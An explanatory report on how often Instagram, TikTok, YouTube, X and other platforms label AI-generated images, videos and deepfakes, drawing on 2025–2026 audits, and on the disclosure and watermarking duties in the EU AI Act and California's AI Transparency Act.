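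An automatic label appears only if the AI tool marks the file, the mark survives editing and copying, and the platform checks for the mark and displays the result. When the Washington Post uploaded a marked video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, only YouTube gave any sign that it was artificial, according to a copy of the newspaper's article in the AI Incident Database.

Platforms also differ in what they require of creators. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found in August 2026 that TikTok and YouTube required labels on realistic AI-made content. Instagram required them for video and audio but not for images, and X did not require them.

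### Tests with AI-made uploads

Researchers can test labels by uploading AI-made files. As in audits where researchers buy their own ads, they already know the correct answer and can compare it with the platform's. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, did this in October 2025 with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said that labelling was a work in progress.

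Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded these to four platforms, with only the videos going to YouTube, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
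|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Overall, the platforms in the September test labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. The samples are small, so YouTube's 5 out of 8, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 86%.

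Instagram went from worst to best in six months. It may well have improved, but the choice of test files also affects the score. A platform tends to label most of a tool's output if it can read that tool's marks, and to miss most of it otherwise. Suppose a platform recognises tool A but not tool B. It will score 50% in a test with one file from each, and 10% in a test with ten files from A and 90 from B. The IPTC, a standards body for news media, reported that in March Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, while LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. Results for each tool are more useful than an overall percentage because they show which platforms miss which tools' output.

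The tests may also have differed in which labels they counted. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in a post's description, which users have to tap to see. Rijsbosch and colleagues separately collected labelled posts and found that the label was directly visible on 60% of those from Instagram and 82% of those from YouTube. A test that counted only directly visible labels would therefore give both platforms lower scores.

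Neither team's results show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs. A platform that labelled every post would have scored 100%, so a better test would also include real photos and videos.

### Labels on posts in circulation

Files uploaded straight from an AI tool are an easy case, since 15 of the 17 in the September test still carried detectable marks. To study other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 and examined 500 by hand, 400 of which came from searches on subjects such as war, floods and elections. They judged 43 of the 400 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a label. Across the whole sample, the deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

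An older study by the non-profit AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results in 2025 and on 23% of Instagram's, though the Instagram figure came from only 13 posts. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* covered only misinformation and found a visible label on 16.5% of the AI-generated examples.

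People who want to deceive have a reason to remove the marks or use a tool that doesn't add any, which probably explains part of the gap between these rates and the upload tests. Platforms also remove marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads, most of the original marks were gone, although OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect their own companies' marks. Someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may upload an unmarked file without meaning to.

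The 33% is uncertain because the researchers could count only the fakes they recognised. Five posts they had judged real or unclear turned out to have an AI label.

Because so many labels are missing, the lack of a label is weak evidence that a post is not a deepfake. Of the 400 posts, 43 (10.8%) were deepfakes. Without the 14 labelled ones, 29 of the remaining 386 (7.5%) were deepfakes. A person who trusted every unlabelled post would be wrong only slightly less often than one who ignored labels and trusted everything. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that labelling some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

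### The EU AI Act's transparency duties

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now requires several of these disclosures. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), companies that develop AI systems (providers) must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI and add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate. Those who use the systems (deployers) must disclose deepfakes, AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

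These duties have applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with the rules on marking and detection. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for companies to show that they comply.

Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't directly require platforms to label every AI-made post that their users upload. Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which may cover much of what appears on social media. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels for deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't make them compulsory. An unlabelled deepfake on Instagram therefore doesn't by itself prove that Meta broke either law.

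California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026 for AI systems with more than a million monthly users. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), further duties for large platforms, sites that host AI systems, and device makers will follow in 2027 and 2028. State authorities can seek penalties, but individuals can't sue under the law.

Both laws also require companies to let people check whether content came from their AI. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies and found none from seven of them. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images made with its own AI. Indicator described the missing tools as an apparent breach of current law. That was more clearly true in California, where the duty applied at once, than in the EU, where older systems had until 2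 December to comply. Now that this deadline has passed, repeating the search would be a fairer test of compliance with the EU rules.
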